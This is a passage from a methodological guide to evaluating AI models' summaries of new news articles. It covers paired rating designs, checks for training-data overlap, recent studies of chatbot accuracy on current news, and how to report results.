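Pairing reduces this number. If both models summarise the same articles and the same person rates both summaries, a confusing article or a harsh rater will tend to lower both scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared effect. If the two models' ratings have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

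√(4 × 0.8² × (1 − ρ) / n).

| Correlation between the two models' ratings | Standard error with 100 articles per group | Articles per group to detect 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no benefit from pairing) | 0.16 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 400 |

A pilot with 50 articles would give a rough idea of the correlation. The evaluator can't pair old and new articles this way because they are different texts, but can match them by outlet, topic and length.

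More ratings won't correct a poor choice of clean model. The comparison assumes that, without overlap, both models' ratings would have fallen by the same amount from old articles to new ones. But the suspect model's training data might include more about the events of 2015 from other sources, which would give it an advantage on old articles even if the benchmark was not in that data. A model that averages 4.5 out of 5 also has little room to do better on old articles, which can hide a difference. It helps to use several clean models and check whether their ratings fall by similar amounts.

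An excess fall of zero doesn't rule out overlap either, because a model that recites a poor reference summary can get lower human ratings for it. For BBC articles, the evaluator can check this by repeating the comparison with ROUGE. To match XSum's format, the evaluator removes the opening sentence from each new article and uses it as the reference.

### How recent models do on current news

The largest recent test of AI on current news measured more than summarising. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers.

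They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, and the other three assistants in 30% to 37%. The BBC had run an earlier round by itself, and its own figure fell from 51% in that round to 37% in this one.

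The topic made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The assistants behind these figures had to find their own sources, so a wrong answer could come from a poor search or an outdated page, and a correct answer with a bad link also counted as a problem. The figures therefore aren't error rates for summarising an article. They also describe products from mid-2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited them in July, after developers had released several newer models.

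Tests from 2026 had mixed results. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact's first report, which covers 22 questions, found many accurate answers, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Both tests, like the EBU's, asked the models questions without giving them an article.

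Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting AI errors, ranks models on how accurately they summarise texts it gives them. Its late-2025 ranking used more than 7,700 texts that it keeps private. The ranking measures the percentage of summaries that Vectara's own detector flags as containing unsupported claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%.

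Those rates may be too high for ordinary news, because the set includes technical manuals and texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They also depend on the detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper about the same ranking, acknowledges limitations in current detection methods and proposes a model judge that works from human-marked examples of errors. Although the collection is private, models may have trained on some of its texts. Vectara's sample news article, for example, quotes an interview with NBC News, so it has probably been on the web.

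None of these studies had people rate current models' summaries of newly published articles supplied to the models. Liu and colleagues' comparison of models with human writers comes closest, but its news articles were older than the models. An evaluator who needs a figure for today's news will have to run the test themselves.

### Reporting the result

A report should give readers enough information to judge what the test ruled out. This includes the model version, the dates of the articles, the settings, the judges and the length of the summaries. It should also state what the developer hasn't disclosed, and limit the conclusion accordingly. An invented example might read:

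The evaluators tested Model X 3.1, released on 2 March, on 400 articles that six news outlets published between 9 March and 5 April. The prompt contained no example summaries, and web search was off. Three readers compared each summary with one by Model Y, without knowing which model had written which. Both models' summaries averaged 50 words. At least two of the three readers preferred Model X's summary on 56% of the articles (95% interval: 51% to 61%). The developer does not disclose whether it trained Model X on CNN/DailyMail, XSum or human ratings of news summaries. The result applies to this version's summaries of new articles from these outlets. It does not show that the model had not already been trained to summarise news, or which stage of training produced the ability.
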